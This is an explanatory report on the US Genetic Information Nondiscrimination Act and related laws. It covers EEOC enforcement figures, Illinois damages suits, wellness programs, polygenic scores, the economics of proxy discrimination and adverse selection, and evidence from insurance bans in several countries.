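Workers file many more charges than lawsuits, so the EEOC's figures cover more disputes. A charge is only an allegation, and many charges that mention GINA also allege other kinds of discrimination. The figures combine counts from Areheart and Roberts, the EEOC's *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data* (2021) and a later EEOC report (2025).

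| Fiscal year | Charges that include GINA | All charges | GINA's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 201 | 99,922 | 0.20% |
| 2014 | 333 | 88,778 | 0.38% |
| 2017 | 206 | 84,254 | 0.24% |
| 2019 | 209 | 72,675 | 0.29% |
| 2020 | 440 | 67,448 | 0.65% |
| 2023 | 361 | 81,055 | 0.45% |

The number of GINA charges rose, fell back and then more than doubled in 2020. The pandemic may explain part of that increase. Employers began screening staff for infection, and the EEOC warned them that asking whether a worker's relatives had COVID-19 would violate GINA. The total number of charges of all kinds filed with the EEOC fell that year, so the increase does not reflect a general rise in complaints.

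Between 2016 and 2020, the EEOC found no reasonable cause to continue in 54 to 71 percent of the GINA charges it closed each year. Between 13 and 31 percent ended with a settlement, another benefit for the worker, or a finding that the complaint had merit. Charges that included GINA brought in only about $500,000 in 2020, out of $333 million for all charges.

The EEOC seldom takes GINA cases to court. Resourceful Finance Pro's *EEOC Recovered Nearly $700M, Prevailed in 97% of Cases in FY 2024* reports that 1.8 percent of the agency's 111 new lawsuits that year, or about two, included a GINA claim.

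The suits the EEOC does bring mostly concern family history. In 2014 it settled its first GINA class action, against the nursing home Founders Pavilion, for $370,000. The home had allegedly asked applicants about their relatives' health during medical examinations, and the suit also included disability and pregnancy claims. In 2023 the retailer Dollar General paid $1 million after the EEOC accused it of making applicants at an Alabama warehouse reveal whether relatives had had cancer, diabetes or heart disease. The agency sued on behalf of 498 applicants who had to answer and others the company had rejected because of their blood pressure or eyesight. Dollar General stopped the examinations for those jobs after the suit began.

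In one recent case, an employer allegedly used genetic information to seek out people with a costly condition as customers, though Congress had expected employers to avoid them. Factor One Source Pharmacy sells expensive drugs for hemophilia, an inherited bleeding disorder. The EEOC alleged that the company asked applicants whether they or their children had hemophilia because it wanted to hire people who needed the drugs. The company then allegedly fired or laid off employees who bought them elsewhere, and kept others with worse performance reviews. It agreed to pay $515,000 in 2024.

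### Illinois and fixed damages

Illinois's Genetic Information Privacy Act, which dates from 1998, also bars employers from asking applicants for genetic information, including family medical history. It covers small employers that GINA exempts. The most important difference is that a person can recover $2,500 for a negligent violation or $15,000 for an intentional or reckless one, plus legal fees, without proving a financial loss.

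If Dollar General had put the same questions to the same 498 applicants in Illinois, the minimum damages, at one violation each, would have been about $1.2 million for negligence and about $7.5 million for recklessness. The actual $1 million settlement also covered the second group of applicants.

These sums attracted little attention for years. But from 2023, plaintiffs' lawyers filed dozens of suits in Illinois, many over questions about relatives' illnesses in pre-employment medical exams. They had already been very successful with the state's law on fingerprints and face scans, which has similar fixed damages. The Massachusetts lie detector law came back into use in much the same way.

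The Illinois suits are another reason not to judge compliance by the number of federal cases. Employers in other states had been asking the same kind of question, but suits jumped in Illinois when lawyers noticed that they could win a fixed sum for each applicant. However, fixed damages can make an old question on a form as expensive as the deliberate use of a DNA test. An employer that asks 1,000 applicants about their parents' health and ignores the answers may owe far more than one that rejects a single applicant because of her genes.

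### Wellness programs

Many American employers run wellness programs to improve workers' health and reduce insurance costs. Workers may fill in a questionnaire about their habits and medical history, or let a nurse measure their weight, blood pressure and cholesterol. GINA lets these programs collect genetic information if workers take part voluntarily and consent in writing.

GINA allows a mandatory program as long as it does not ask for genetic information. San Antonio's fire department required its staff to have a physical examination with blood and urine tests, a chest X-ray and a stress test. In *Ortiz v. City of San Antonio Fire Department* (2015), a federal appeals court held that none of these was a genetic test because none looked for genotypes, mutations or changes in chromosomes. Moraine's program broke the law because its questionnaire asked about family history.

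Congress did not say how large a reward an employer can offer before a program stops being voluntary. In 2016 the EEOC allowed employers to offer up to 30 percent of the cost of health coverage for joining a program that collected medical information, including information about a spouse's health. Employers still could not pay for a spouse's genetic test results or for information about a child's illnesses.

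On a plan that cost $6,000 a year, the maximum reward would have been $1,800, so a worker who kept her medical history private would have paid $1,800 more than a colleague who disclosed his. AARP, which represents older Americans, sued the EEOC, arguing that such sums coerced people into revealing conditions like diabetes and heart disease, which are more common among older workers.

In *AARP v. EEOC* (2017), a federal judge found that the EEOC had not adequately explained why it considered a program with a 30 percent incentive voluntary. He struck down the incentive rules, effective January 1, 2019, without deciding what the limit should be. In January 2021 the EEOC proposed allowing only trivial rewards, such as a water bottle, but withdrew the proposal the next month. No new limit appears to have replaced the old one.

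The exception for wellness programs is the most likely to weaken the ban on asking for genetic information. The other five exceptions cover accidents or fairly specialized needs, but almost any employer can start a wellness program. The law still forbids employers to fire anyone because of what they learn this way, but that protection depends on the confidentiality rules and on a worker's ability to prove what influenced a decision. Workers have usually lost claims of that kind.

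### Polygenic scores

When GINA passed, a typical genetic test looked for a mutation in a single gene, whereas newer polygenic scores combine many variants. Park and colleagues examined how the act applies to these scores by working through the cases of three hypothetical employees, all aged 30.

Alicia works in a chemical factory and is healthy. Her score shows a high risk of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and her employer finds out and fires her. GINA forbids this because she has no symptoms and the score comes from a genetic test. She might also sue under the ADA if she can show that her employer regarded her as disabled.

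Barry is a healthy construction worker with a high genetic risk score for heart disease. He needs to avoid the most stressful tasks to reduce his risk, but his employer refuses to change his duties. Neither GINA nor the ADA helps him. GINA forbids an employer to act against someone because of a genetic risk but doesn't require it to make adjustments for that risk. The ADA requires reasonable adjustments for people with disabilities, but not for someone whom an employer merely regards as disabled.

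Charlie works in a chemical factory and sometimes feels slightly short of breath. His genetic score shows a high risk of pulmonary fibrosis, and he reveals it when he asks for less exposure to irritants. If his employer refuses, he has no remedy, because his symptoms are too mild to qualify as a disability under the ADA. If it fires him and blames poor performance, GINA helps only if he can prove that the reason was the score rather than his work or his symptoms.

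The ADA is an unreliable fallback for Charlie. One federal appeals court has held that a mutation that merely predisposes someone to cancer is not a disability, and several have held that the ADA does not apply when an employer acts on a belief about a future condition. The Supreme Court has not settled either point. An employer might also use the score to argue in its defense that the job would endanger his health.

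Barry and Charlie could both benefit from their predictions if their employers cooperated, but to ask for help, they have to reveal their results. GINA protects workers by keeping genetic information from employers, so it does little for workers who want to share it. This is odd for a law that Congress passed partly to encourage genetic testing, and Park and colleagues suggest that policymakers look for ways to help such workers.

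Many newer scores combine DNA with other data, such as age, diet, smoking, weight and laboratory results. GINA excludes some of these other data from its definition of genetic information. *Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications of Gene‐Environment Interaction Research* (2024) says it is unclear whether the act covers polygenic scores at all. Park and colleagues argue that it does, and that adding other data to genetic information does not remove its protection. Their view is more convincing, because an employer that obtains a score based partly on someone's DNA has obtained information about that person's genetic test, however much the other data contribute. Park and colleagues still recommend that Congress say so explicitly, since no court has ruled on the question.

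Their argument does not extend to a score that uses no genetic information. An employer could estimate Barry's risk of heart disease from his age, weight and smoking without using his DNA or family history, and GINA would not apply. GINA may not cover epigenetic tests either. These read chemical marks, such as those left by smoking, that affect how genes work without changing the DNA sequence. The law professor Mark Rothstein, whom Areheart and Roberts quote, called the act scientifically "frozen in time."

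Better medicine may also shorten how long GINA protects someone. The EEOC's rules count a disease as having appeared once a suitable doctor could reasonably diagnose it, unless the diagnosis would rest mainly on genetic information. A person with a high score may get a scan that finds the disease years before symptoms. She could then lose GINA's protection for that disease because she followed up on her test result, although her employer still could not act on the score itself.

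### Failure or privacy law

Most legal scholars who have assessed GINA consider it a disappointment. Its sponsors wanted people to take genetic tests without fear, yet medical testing rates stayed roughly flat during the act's first decade. Demand for home tests increased later, but that was after the government approved direct sales in 2017. Few people know about the act, which makes it even less likely that it changed many people's minds.

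Critics also call the act unnecessary. Genetic discrimination was rare before 2008, and the lack of successful cases since then suggests that it remained rare. In 2010 the Affordable Care Act barred health insurers from refusing people or charging them more because of their health, whether the reason was genetic or not. That made much of Title I redundant. Title I still stops insurers from asking for genetic information, and its redundant parts would matter again if Congress repealed the 2010 law.

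Areheart and Roberts accept much of this criticism but argue that GINA has become a useful privacy law. Judges have broadly interpreted its ban on asking for genetic information, and the EEOC has won money for applicants who had to answer a forbidden question, even if they suffered no other harm. Areheart and Roberts propose similar bans for other sensitive information, such as employees' social media profiles, web searches and fitness-tracker data.

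They are right that the act's ban on asking for genetic information has been its most useful part. It gives workers a claim they can prove, often with the employer's own form, and a settlement can stop the practice for everyone who applies later. The evidence for wider success is weaker. Their review found five clear wins in more than eight years, and nobody has counted how many employers stopped asking about family history because of the act.

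The ban also does not stop employers from predicting workers' health from other data. A company could buy predictions of which workers may develop diabetes, based on their shopping or web browsing. If the predictions use no genetic tests or family history, the company has not requested, required or purchased genetic information, and GINA does not forbid it to act on them.

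## Economic theory: what happens when a predictor is banned

A company that predicts diabetes from shopping records may not be trying to get around GINA. A statistical model that loses one predictor shifts weight onto the remaining data correlated with it, and a short formula gives the size of the shift. Economic theory also covers how customers and employers behave when a law hides a fact from one side of a deal.

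### How a banned fact returns

Suppose an insurer forecasts each customer's monthly claims, y, from two facts and charges the forecast as its price. G records whether the customer carries a certain gene variant, and Z whether she belongs to an online group for families with a related disease. Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The true relationship is:

y = a + bG + cZ + error

Here b is the extra cost of the variant among people with the same Z, and c is the extra cost of membership among people with the same G. Members are also more likely to carry the variant:

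G = d + δZ + error

The slope δ comes from regressing G on Z. In this case it is simply the gap between members and non-members in the share who carry the variant. If a law bans G, the insurer can fit its model only on Z. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the result:

y = (a + bd) + (c + bδ)Z + error

The weight on Z changes from c to c + bδ, an effect statisticians call omitted-variable bias. Suppose b is $10, c is $2, and 40 percent of members and 10 percent of non-members carry the variant, so δ, the difference, is 0.3. The weight on membership then rises from $2 to $5, and the added $3 comes from the banned variable.

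If a is $50, the insurer charges non-members $51 and members $56. A member without the variant pays $4 more than she costs the insurer. A member who carries it costs $62 and pays $56, so she still benefits from the ban.

None of the banned fact's effect returns through the permitted data if the banned fact does not help predict the outcome (b is 0) or has no link to the permitted data (δ is 0). With thousands of permitted facts instead of one, δZ becomes the model's best estimate of G from all of them. The better the estimate, the less the ban changes the model's predictions.

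Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, measured the effect in records of 264,379 men whom New York City courts released before trial. They predicted who would fail to appear in court, with and without race in the model. A drunk driving charge lowered a man's predicted risk by 6.4 percentage points with race in the model and by 7.2 points without it. White defendants faced that charge three times as often as Black defendants, so it partly served as a proxy for being white. Most other weights changed less, because race added only 3.5 points after accounting for the other facts. In a hypothetical example where race added 33 points, removing it raised the weight on a criminal record from 54.1 to 70.7 points.

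Every input they tested was correlated with race. A rule against all proxies would therefore leave such a model with almost nothing to use.

Regulators can use the same comparison as a test by modeling a firm's prices with and without the protected trait and checking how far the other weights move. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) applies this test to quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers. The standard formula for statistical uncertainty flagged none of them, but it wrongly treats the two models as independent when both describe the same fixed list of prices. With the corrected formula, the shift was statistically significant at all 34 insurers and large enough to flag at 16. The data covered zip codes and estimated race, so Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of the method, not as findings about any insurer.

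### A remedy that needs the banned data

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to remove the proxy effect while keeping the permitted data. Their method first fits the model with G included, which gives the true weights of $10 for G and $2 for membership. It then replaces each person's G with the average when predicting. If half the insurer's customers are members, a quarter of all customers carry the variant, and the forecast becomes $52.50 for non-members and $54.50 for members, which brings the gap back to $2.

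| Customer | Expected cost | Price with G banned | Price under the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-member, no variant | $50 | $51 | $52.50 |
| Non-member, variant | $60 | $51 | $52.50 |
| Member, no variant | $52 | $56 | $54.50 |
| Member, variant | $62 | $56 | $54.50 |

The second step matters because using each person's own G would remove the hidden effect by bringing back open discrimination. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, a 2018 machine-learning paper, makes the same point.

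The remedy makes prices somewhat less accurate. Members cost $56 on average but pay $54.50, which is $1.50 too little, and non-members pay $1.50 too much. Dropping Z as well would be worse, because everyone would pay $53.50 and each group's price would be $2.50 away from its average cost. When Pope and Sydnor claim that their method maintains accuracy, they are comparing it with dropping Z too. They illustrated it with data from a US program that predicts which unemployed workers most need help finding a job.

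Even $1.50 matters in a competitive market, because a rival that fits its model on Z alone can offer non-members $51 and win them over. The remedy therefore probably works only if every insurer has to use it. Huang and Hooker also note that a fair forecast of costs does not guarantee fair prices, because insurers adjust prices to what customers will pay.

The method also fails when the proxy matches the banned predictor exactly. If every member carried the variant and no one else did, a regression could not separate the weight on membership from the weight on the variant. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) describes a similar problem with defining proxies this way. When one fact fully determines another, both predict the outcome equally well, even if only one is the nearer cause.

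The most serious obstacle is legal. The firm has to hold G to fit the model, and both GINA and Regulation B restrict collecting such data. An outside researcher might fit the model on volunteers' data and give the firm only the weights, but a law that forbids every use of G could rule that out too.

If the trait is race, these methods may also be unconstitutional. Ho and Xiang (2020) warn in *Affirmative Algorithms* that courts are likely to see them as affirmative action, since recent rulings on university admissions reject formal weights for race whatever their purpose. Yang and Dobbie reply that the remedy gives the same forecast to two people who differ only in race. This is a good defense of Pope and Sydnor's method, which never gives anyone points for race, but a court that objects to any use of racial data may not accept the argument.

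### Proxies that nobody chose

In the twentieth century, banks and insurers refused to serve mostly Black neighborhoods to covertly avoid Black customers. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that AI makes such discrimination "virtually inevitable", even when nobody intends it, if a law bans a trait with predictive power that the permitted data cannot capture more directly.

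They define proxy discrimination narrowly, as a neutral practice that harms a protected group and that the firm finds useful at least partly because of that harm. They imagine a life insurer that uses AI and charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. The insurer is discriminating by proxy on genes, because membership would probably stop predicting claims if the model had data on who carried the variants. It is probably not discriminating by proxy on race, even if Black applicants pay more, because membership would predict claims equally well if the model had data on each applicant's race.

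People rarely discriminate by proxy without meaning to, and regulators can usually prevent it by checking obvious proxies such as zip codes. But a machine-learning system searches for any pattern that predicts its target, whatever the reason for the pattern. If a law bans the use of genetic tests and family history, the system may find the same information in television habits, spending or location. The firm may not know this is happening, so a ban on disparate treatment would not cover it.

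The proxy effect depends on δ, so "inevitable" is too strong. Someone who carries a rare variant but has no symptoms, affected relatives or test result may shop and watch television like everyone else, and more data would not help much in identifying the variant. The argument is more convincing for traits that shape daily life, such as sex or an illness the person already has.

Prince and Schwarcz accept that AI can reduce some discrimination. If employers use sex or race only as a rough guide to something they could measure, such as a college degree, cheaper data lets them check the degree itself. They also treat credit scores in car insurance as a doubtful case. Critics say the scores stand in for race and income, but much of the evidence suggests they predict claims because they reflect how careful people are. So a gap between groups is not enough to show whether a predictor is acting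 as a proxy.

Prince and Schwarcz argue that a proxy can be harmful even when it is accurate, because laws such as GINA deliberately ban accurate predictions to protect people from certain outcomes. In their view, it hardly matters to a woman who loses a job whether the employer used her test result or her browsing. They are right about the job, but GINA's sponsors also wanted people to take genetic tests without fear. A proxy that works whether or not she takes the test gives her no new reason to avoid it. A proxy that picks up what people do after a bad result, such as joining a support group, would discourage testing.

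### Removing sex from a lending model

Leaving out a protected trait can also hurt the group the law is meant to protect. Suppose equal numbers of men and women have identical credit files, and 6 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men default. A model that leaves out sex would forecast an 8 percent default rate for all of them. A lender that rejects anyone with a forecast above 7 percent would then turn down the women, who would have qualified with a forecast of 6 percent.

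In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (2022), Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues tested this with a large public data set from a global online lender. They simulated three kinds of law for non-mortgage loans. The first lets lenders collect gender and use it in the model, the second lets them collect it but not use it as an input, and the third forbids them to collect it. US rules for mortgages resemble the second, and those for credit cards and car loans resemble the third.

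In the simulations, keeping gender out of the models made discrimination against women worse. Ovchinnikov (2022) concludes in a summary of the study, *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*, that collecting gender data may reduce discrimination and raise profits. The researchers argue in Smith School of Business' *AI Bias When Antidiscrimination Laws Turn Sour* that lenders with the data could at least check their models for bias and adjust how they build them.

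The result comes from one lender's data and should not hold for every group. Removing gender from the model hurts women in the example because they default less often than their files suggest. Removing a trait helps a group whose default rate is higher than its files suggest. In Yang and Dobbie's hypothetical example, the average forecast risk was 60 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants when the model used race, and 35 points higher when it did not. Pope and Sydnor's method cut the gap to 27 points.

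### When low-risk customers leave

A firm barred from using a predictor can recover some of the lost information from proxies. An insurer that cannot do so faces adverse selection, because its customers may know about a risk that it cannot ask about or price.

Suppose 100 people buy the same insurance policy. Ninety-five have an expected cost of $100 a year, and five know from a genetic test that theirs is $1,100. An insurer that could see the results would charge each group its own cost. If the law forbids that, the insurer has to charge everyone the average, which is $15,000 divided by 100, or $150. If 20 of the low-risk customers decide that $150 is too much and leave, the remaining 80 people cost $13,000 and the price rises to $162.50, which may drive out more of the low-risk customers.

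The spiral stops when all the remaining low-risk customers would rather pay the current price than go without insurance. Many people will pay more than their expected cost because a large loss would hurt them badly. If the 75 low-risk customers who remain would all pay $165, the price stays at $162.50. If 20 of them would pay no more than $160, they leave too, and the price rises to about $183. In the worst case, only the five high-risk people are left, paying $1,100 each, which is what they would have paid without the law.

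Several things can prevent adverse selection. Customers cannot leave if the law requires them to have insurance, and they rarely want to if an employer pays most of the premium. Adverse selection also requires customers to know more about their risk than the insurer does, so banning insurers from using a test that hardly anyone has taken should have little effect. The effect could grow as more people buy polygenic scores.

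The amount of cover people can buy also matters. If each of the five high-risk people bought two policies, the average cost per policy would rise from $150 to about $195, even before anyone left. Life insurance customers can often buy as much cover as they want, while a second health policy is much less useful. This supports treating life and health insurance differently, as GINA does.

Adverse selection and proxies partly offset each other. An insurer that can guess the banned fact from permitted data can still charge high-risk customers more, so fewer low-risk customers leave, but the law protects fewer people. An insurer without good proxies has to spread the cost across all its customers, as the law intends, and risks losing the low-risk ones. Critics therefore cannot assume that proxies and adverse selection will both make the same law fail completely.

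### Judging people by their group

Economists have two main explanations for discrimination. CCCOnline's open textbook *The Economics of Discrimination* describes the first as a taste. For example, a landlord may rent only to people of one religion and give up income to do so. The second is statistical discrimination, in which an employer judges members of a group by the group's average because the employer expects to gain from it, not out of dislike for the group.

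Suppose that 30 percent of a shop's young applicants have defaulted on a debt, compared with 10 percent of its older ones, and the manager thinks people who default are more likely to steal. If she can see credit reports, she rejects the applicants who defaulted and treats the rest alike. If the law bans the reports, she can infer only that a young applicant is three times as likely to have defaulted. She may then prefer older applicants, and the 70 percent of young applicants with clean records lose the evidence that they never defaulted.

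The proxy formula applies here with the roles reversed, so G is now the credit record and Z is being young. If age adds no information once the manager has seen the record, c is 0. After the ban, the weight on being young becomes bδ, where δ is 0.2. If she expects a person who has defaulted to cost her $1,000 more, she will treat each young applicant as costing $200 more.

The ban also helps people who have defaulted, especially older ones, because they now look to the manager like average members of their age group. Whether young applicants lose overall depends on how many she turns down because of their age and how many young people with bad records she now hires.

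The effect should be weaker if the manager cannot see which group an applicant belongs to, or if she has other evidence, such as references. The law should also prevent it when the group is a race. Starr (2023) writes in *Statistical Discrimination* that the US Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to accept generalizations about groups as an excuse for otherwise illegal discrimination. But she finds the practice widespread, including in medical formulas that make it harder for Black patients to get care than for others with the same symptoms. An employer who does this without saying so is even harder to catch.

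### Predictions that field evidence can test

Researchers can test the theory by comparing people, prices or hiring before and after a ban, or between places with and without one. If it is right, they should find that:

- **Proxies:** Gaps between the groups that the banned fact separates shrink but do not disappear. They shrink least where firms hold plenty of related data.
- **Adverse selection:** People who know that they are high-risk buy more insurance after a ban, and prices rise. Both effects are larger where buying is voluntary and customers choose the amount.
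- **Statistical discrimination:** Employers that lose access to individual records hire fewer people with clean records from groups with worse averages.
- **Useless predictors:** A ban on a method that predicts nothing causes none of these effects, unless employers wrongly believe that it works.

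## Before-and-after studies: insurance, genetic testing and hiring

Economists cannot randomly choose which states ban a predictor, but they can look for natural experiments and compare outcomes in states that passed a ban with outcomes in states that did not.

Suppose a state bars employers from using credit reports, and the share of residents with poor credit who have jobs rises from 60 to 63 percent. In neighboring states without such a law, the share rises from 58 to 60 percent over the same years. The estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two increases, or one percentage point. The states can start at different levels, but the method assumes that without the law the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups of states.

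That assumption fails if legislators acted because a problem was getting worse in their state, or if something else changed there at the same time. People can also cross a border to avoid the law, as couples in Maharashtra probably did to get fetal sex tests. When states act in different years, the usual method partly compares late adopters with early ones, and if the early laws are still taking effect, the estimate can be too small or even have the wrong sign. Economists understood this well only after about 2018, so older studies of this kind may be less reliable than they look. A law that covers a whole country at once, like GINA, leaves almost nobody outside it for comparison.

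### State genetic privacy laws

Most states had their own genetic privacy laws before Congress passed GINA. Miller and Tucker (2015), in *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine and Genetic Testing*, used the differences between these laws to study who took genetic tests for cancer risk. Their data came from a national health survey of 81,543 people in 2000, 2005 and 2010. Only 0.54 percent of them had taken such a test.

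They sorted the genetic laws into three kinds and also looked at general health privacy laws. These are their estimates when they considered all the laws together:

| State law | Change in share tested, in percentage points | Change relative to the 0.54% average |
|---|---|---|
| Consent rule: people must give informed consent before someone tests them or obtains their genetic data | −0.45 | −83% |
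| Use restriction: employers or insurers may not discriminate on genetic data | +0.08 (not statistically significant) | +16% |
| Control over data: people must agree to each later disclosure, or own the data | +0.37 | +69% |
| General health privacy law that limits disclosure | +0.30 | +56% |

*How privacy policies affect genetic testing*, MIT News' summary of the published study, reports an 83 percent increase in testing under laws that give patients control and a 69 percent decrease under consent rules. Either the estimates changed before publication or someone swapped the two figures.

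Consent rules seem to have reduced testing partly because hospitals that had to meet them were less likely to offer it. Hearing about the risks may also put people off. The editorial *Protecting against genetic discrimination requires more than a law* (2026) cites a study in which people were 50 percent less likely to take a test when told how it might affect their insurance.

Several checks suggest that the laws caused these changes. Genetic privacy laws had no significant effect on flu shots or HIV tests, so a state's general interest in health care probably does not explain the results. Consent rules had a larger estimated effect on people who thought their cancer risk was high and so had the most to lose from a leak. Miller and Tucker quote a researcher who called the state laws "very sparse and random". If so, legislatures were less likely to have been responding to demand for tests.

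The result on control over data is less certain than the one on consent rules. When Miller and Tucker looked at control laws alone, the estimated effect was close to zero. It became positive only after they accounted for consent rules, because states often had both kinds of law.

Use restrictions had no detectable effect on genetic testing. Miller and Tucker suggest that the laws may have been too narrow or too poorly enforced to reassure people. Patients worried about discrimination could already pay for a test themselves and keep the result private. The laws might also have made patients more willing to take tests but insurers less willing to pay for them.

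But the study could easily have missed a real effect. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of nearly 0.4, a wide range when the average is 0.54. About 89 percent of the people in the survey already lived under a state use restriction, which means few states changed their rules. The study is good evidence against a large surge in testing, but it cannot rule out a 50 percent increase.

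Miller and Tucker also treated everyone in the 2010 survey as covered by GINA and again found no significant effect. That test relied on a single survey taken soon after the act took effect. In the abstract of the published version, *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine, and Genetic Testing*, they make the claim only for state laws.

### Testing after the federal act

Testing rose after 2008, but the increase is hard to attribute to GINA. Green, Lautenbach and McGuire (2015) wrote in *GINA, Genetic Discrimination, and Genomic Medicine* that genetic testing had increased dramatically in the previous six years, but Areheart and Roberts described medical testing rates as roughly flat over the act's first decade. The two accounts may refer to different tests, since the number of tests on the market grew quickly while only a small share of people took one for inherited cancer risk.

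Researchers have followed tests for BRCA variants most closely. *Trends in utilization and costs of BRCA testing among women aged 18–64* covers 2003 to 2014. The share of women who paid nothing for the test rose in 2013 and 2014, after seven years of general decline, as the government clarified that the Affordable Care Act covered it. In May 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie announced that she had had a double mastectomy after a positive BRCA test. Sunita Desai and Anupam Jena reported in the *BMJ* in 2016 that testing among insured American women rose 64 percent in the 15 working days after her announcement. In June 2013 the Supreme Court invalidated patents that had let one company control the test.

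Growth then slowed. According to *BRCA genetic testing utilization and expenditures*, testing among privately insured women rose by 10.2 percent a year in 2014 and 2015 but by 1.7 percent a year from 2016 to 2019. It fell by 34.4 percent in 2020, during the pandemic. In 2022 it was still below its earlier level, even though median spending on the full test had dropped by 68 percent since 2013. Price, insurance coverage and publicity explain these changes better than discrimination law, which hardly changed in those years.

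### Huntington's disease and long-term care insurance

Long-term care insurance, which pays for a nursing home or help at home, is one place to look for adverse selection. The clearest case is Huntington's, an inherited brain disease. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Private Information about Health Risks Can Undermine Insurance Markets* reports that an accurate test has existed since 1993. People with the mutation typically begin to decline between the ages of 30 and 50 and may need care for about twenty years.

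*Genetic Adverse Selection* (Oster, Shoulson and colleagues, 2009) studied people at risk of Huntington's disease and found that those who carried the mutation were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance. The study compares groups of people rather than places with and without a law, but it shows that people with a serious genetic risk buy more insurance when they can.

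Such a rare disease could not do much damage to the market by itself. Suppose that ten in every 100,000 adults have the mutation and that half of them own a policy, compared with 10 percent of all adults. They would then hold five of about 10,000 policies. Even if each of those five cost the insurer 20 times as much as an ordinary policy, premiums would rise by only about 1 percent.

Common variants could have a much larger effect. About a quarter of people carry a version of the APOE gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, and in one small randomized trial, people who learned that they had it were much more likely than others to change their long-term care insurance. If a fifth of adults carried a variant that doubled their expected cost, and carriers were twice as likely as non-carriers to buy a policy, premiums would be about 11 percent higher than if both groups bought at the same rate.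 Oster and colleagues argued that even a limited increase in genetic information could threaten private long-term care insurance.

### Washington's HIV law

In 1986 the city council of Washington, DC, barred insurers from using HIV tests to decide who could buy life, health or disability insurance. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case, the law's sponsor, John Ray, thought that insurers had panicked and that nobody had properly established how well the test predicted AIDS. No other American jurisdiction had banned every kind of AIDS testing by insurers. The law also forbade insurers to use facts such as occupation, marital status or sexual orientation to guess who might develop the disease.

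The proxy rule addressed a real problem in California, which had already barred insurers from using the HIV antibody test. Some insurers there instead ordered a count of the immune cells that the virus destroys.

Insurers sued to block the Washington law and lost. Most companies selling individual life insurance in the city then stopped writing new policies there. Congress, which has the final say over the city's laws and budget, also pressed for repeal. The D.C. Council's *Prohibition of Discrimination in the Provision of Insurance Amendment Act of 1988* then removed the core of the ban. Under the current D.C. code, insurers apply standard underwriting to people who test positive under an approved protocol.

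This is the closest any of these laws came to the collapse that insurers predict. Economists describe a gradual spiral, but these insurers left before they could have seen many extra claims. They had good reason to fear them, because HIV was usually fatal at the time and people could buy large policies soon after a positive test. Leaving also cost them little, since Washington was a small market and its residents could often buy insurance in Maryland or Virginia. The withdrawal may also have been a warning to larger states considering similar laws.

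### Britain, Canada and Australia

Britain, Canada and Australia have restricted life insurers' use of genetic tests, and insurers have not withdrawn as they did in Washington. Insurers in all three countries can still ask about diseases in an applicant's family.

| | Britain | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2001, with later revisions | 2017 | October 8, 2026 |
| Type of rule | Agreement between government and industry | Criminal law | Law with civil and criminal penalties |
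| Predictive results that insurers may demand | Huntington's disease only, for death cover above £500,000 | None | None |

*Uninsurable because of a genetic test* describes the British and Canadian rules. The British exception covers Huntington's disease, which worries insurers most, and leaves every other predictive result protected, however large the policy. Singapore also has a partial ban, but it exempts BRCA results as well as Huntington's disease. The editorial on genetic discrimination argues that this partial ban still discourages testing, because people don't know beforehand whether their result will be exempt.

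Actuaries predicted that banning insurers from using genetic test results would cause heavy losses in Canada. Robert Howard's 2014 report for the Canadian Institute of Actuaries estimated that a ban would raise death rates among insured people aged 20 to 60 by about 36 percent for men and 58 percent for women. Studies for Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that a ban was unlikely to harm insurers significantly. In the nine years since the Canadian act passed, nobody appears to have published evidence of losses close to Howard's estimate.

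The Australian government looked for such evidence before it wrote its own law. *Use of genetic testing information by life insurers* (Australian Treasury, 2024) found no sign of the predicted losses in countries with similar rules, and the insurers and actuaries the Treasury consulted provided no evidence of them. This is reassuring, but life insurance losses take a long time to appear. Someone who learns of a cancer mutation at 35 and buys a large policy may not die until decades later. Britain's 25 years of experience is therefore more informative than Canada's nine, although Britain still lets insurers see the results they worry about most.

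A ban also does not guarantee that people can get insurance. *Massively Parallel Sequencing for Rare Genetic Disorders* cites a British study in which people with BRCA variants had trouble buying insurance even after the restrictions began. Insurers could still ask about relatives with cancer.

Australia's insurers first tried to regulate themselves. From July 2019 they agreed not to ask for genetic results unless an applicant wanted more than a set amount of cover, such as A$500,000 payable on death. In 2022 they made more than 200,000 underwriting decisions, and applicants disclosed a genetic test in 1,674 of them. The test made no difference in 1,353 cases, helped the customer in 231 and hurt them in 90. Most of those 90 could still buy a policy, but at a higher price or with exclusions. The figures leave out people who avoided a test or never applied because they expected a bad result.

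The Treasury estimated that adverse selection under a total ban would cost about A$900,000 a year, considering only Huntington's disease. At 8.4 diagnosed cases per 100,000 people, about 21 of the 250,000 underwriting decisions made each year would involve an applicant with the disease. The Treasury assumed that 3 percent of these applicants, or 0.63 people, would have no family history to disclose, and that each would buy about A$1.43 million of death cover, double the median.

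That estimate is probably too low. It leaves out other conditions, and it relies on diagnosed cases, which exclude younger carriers of the mutation who are still healthy, the group most able to use private information. On the other hand, it counts every payout as a loss without subtracting the premiums these customers would pay.

The estimated benefit of the ban is no more certain. The Treasury assumed that each year between 1 and 10 percent of people who would otherwise take a genetic test put it off because of life insurance, and that a total ban would end this. Miller and Tucker's results give little support to the second assumption. The Treasury also found no evidence on whether bans had increased testing in other countries.

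Some Australian evidence supports the ban. Ovarian Cancer Australia, a patient group, asked people who had turned down genetic testing for their reasons. The share who mentioned uncertainty about life insurance fell from 26 percent in 2018 to 13 percent in 2022, after the insurers' voluntary limits began. The comparison has no control group and covers only people who refused a test, but the drop is large.

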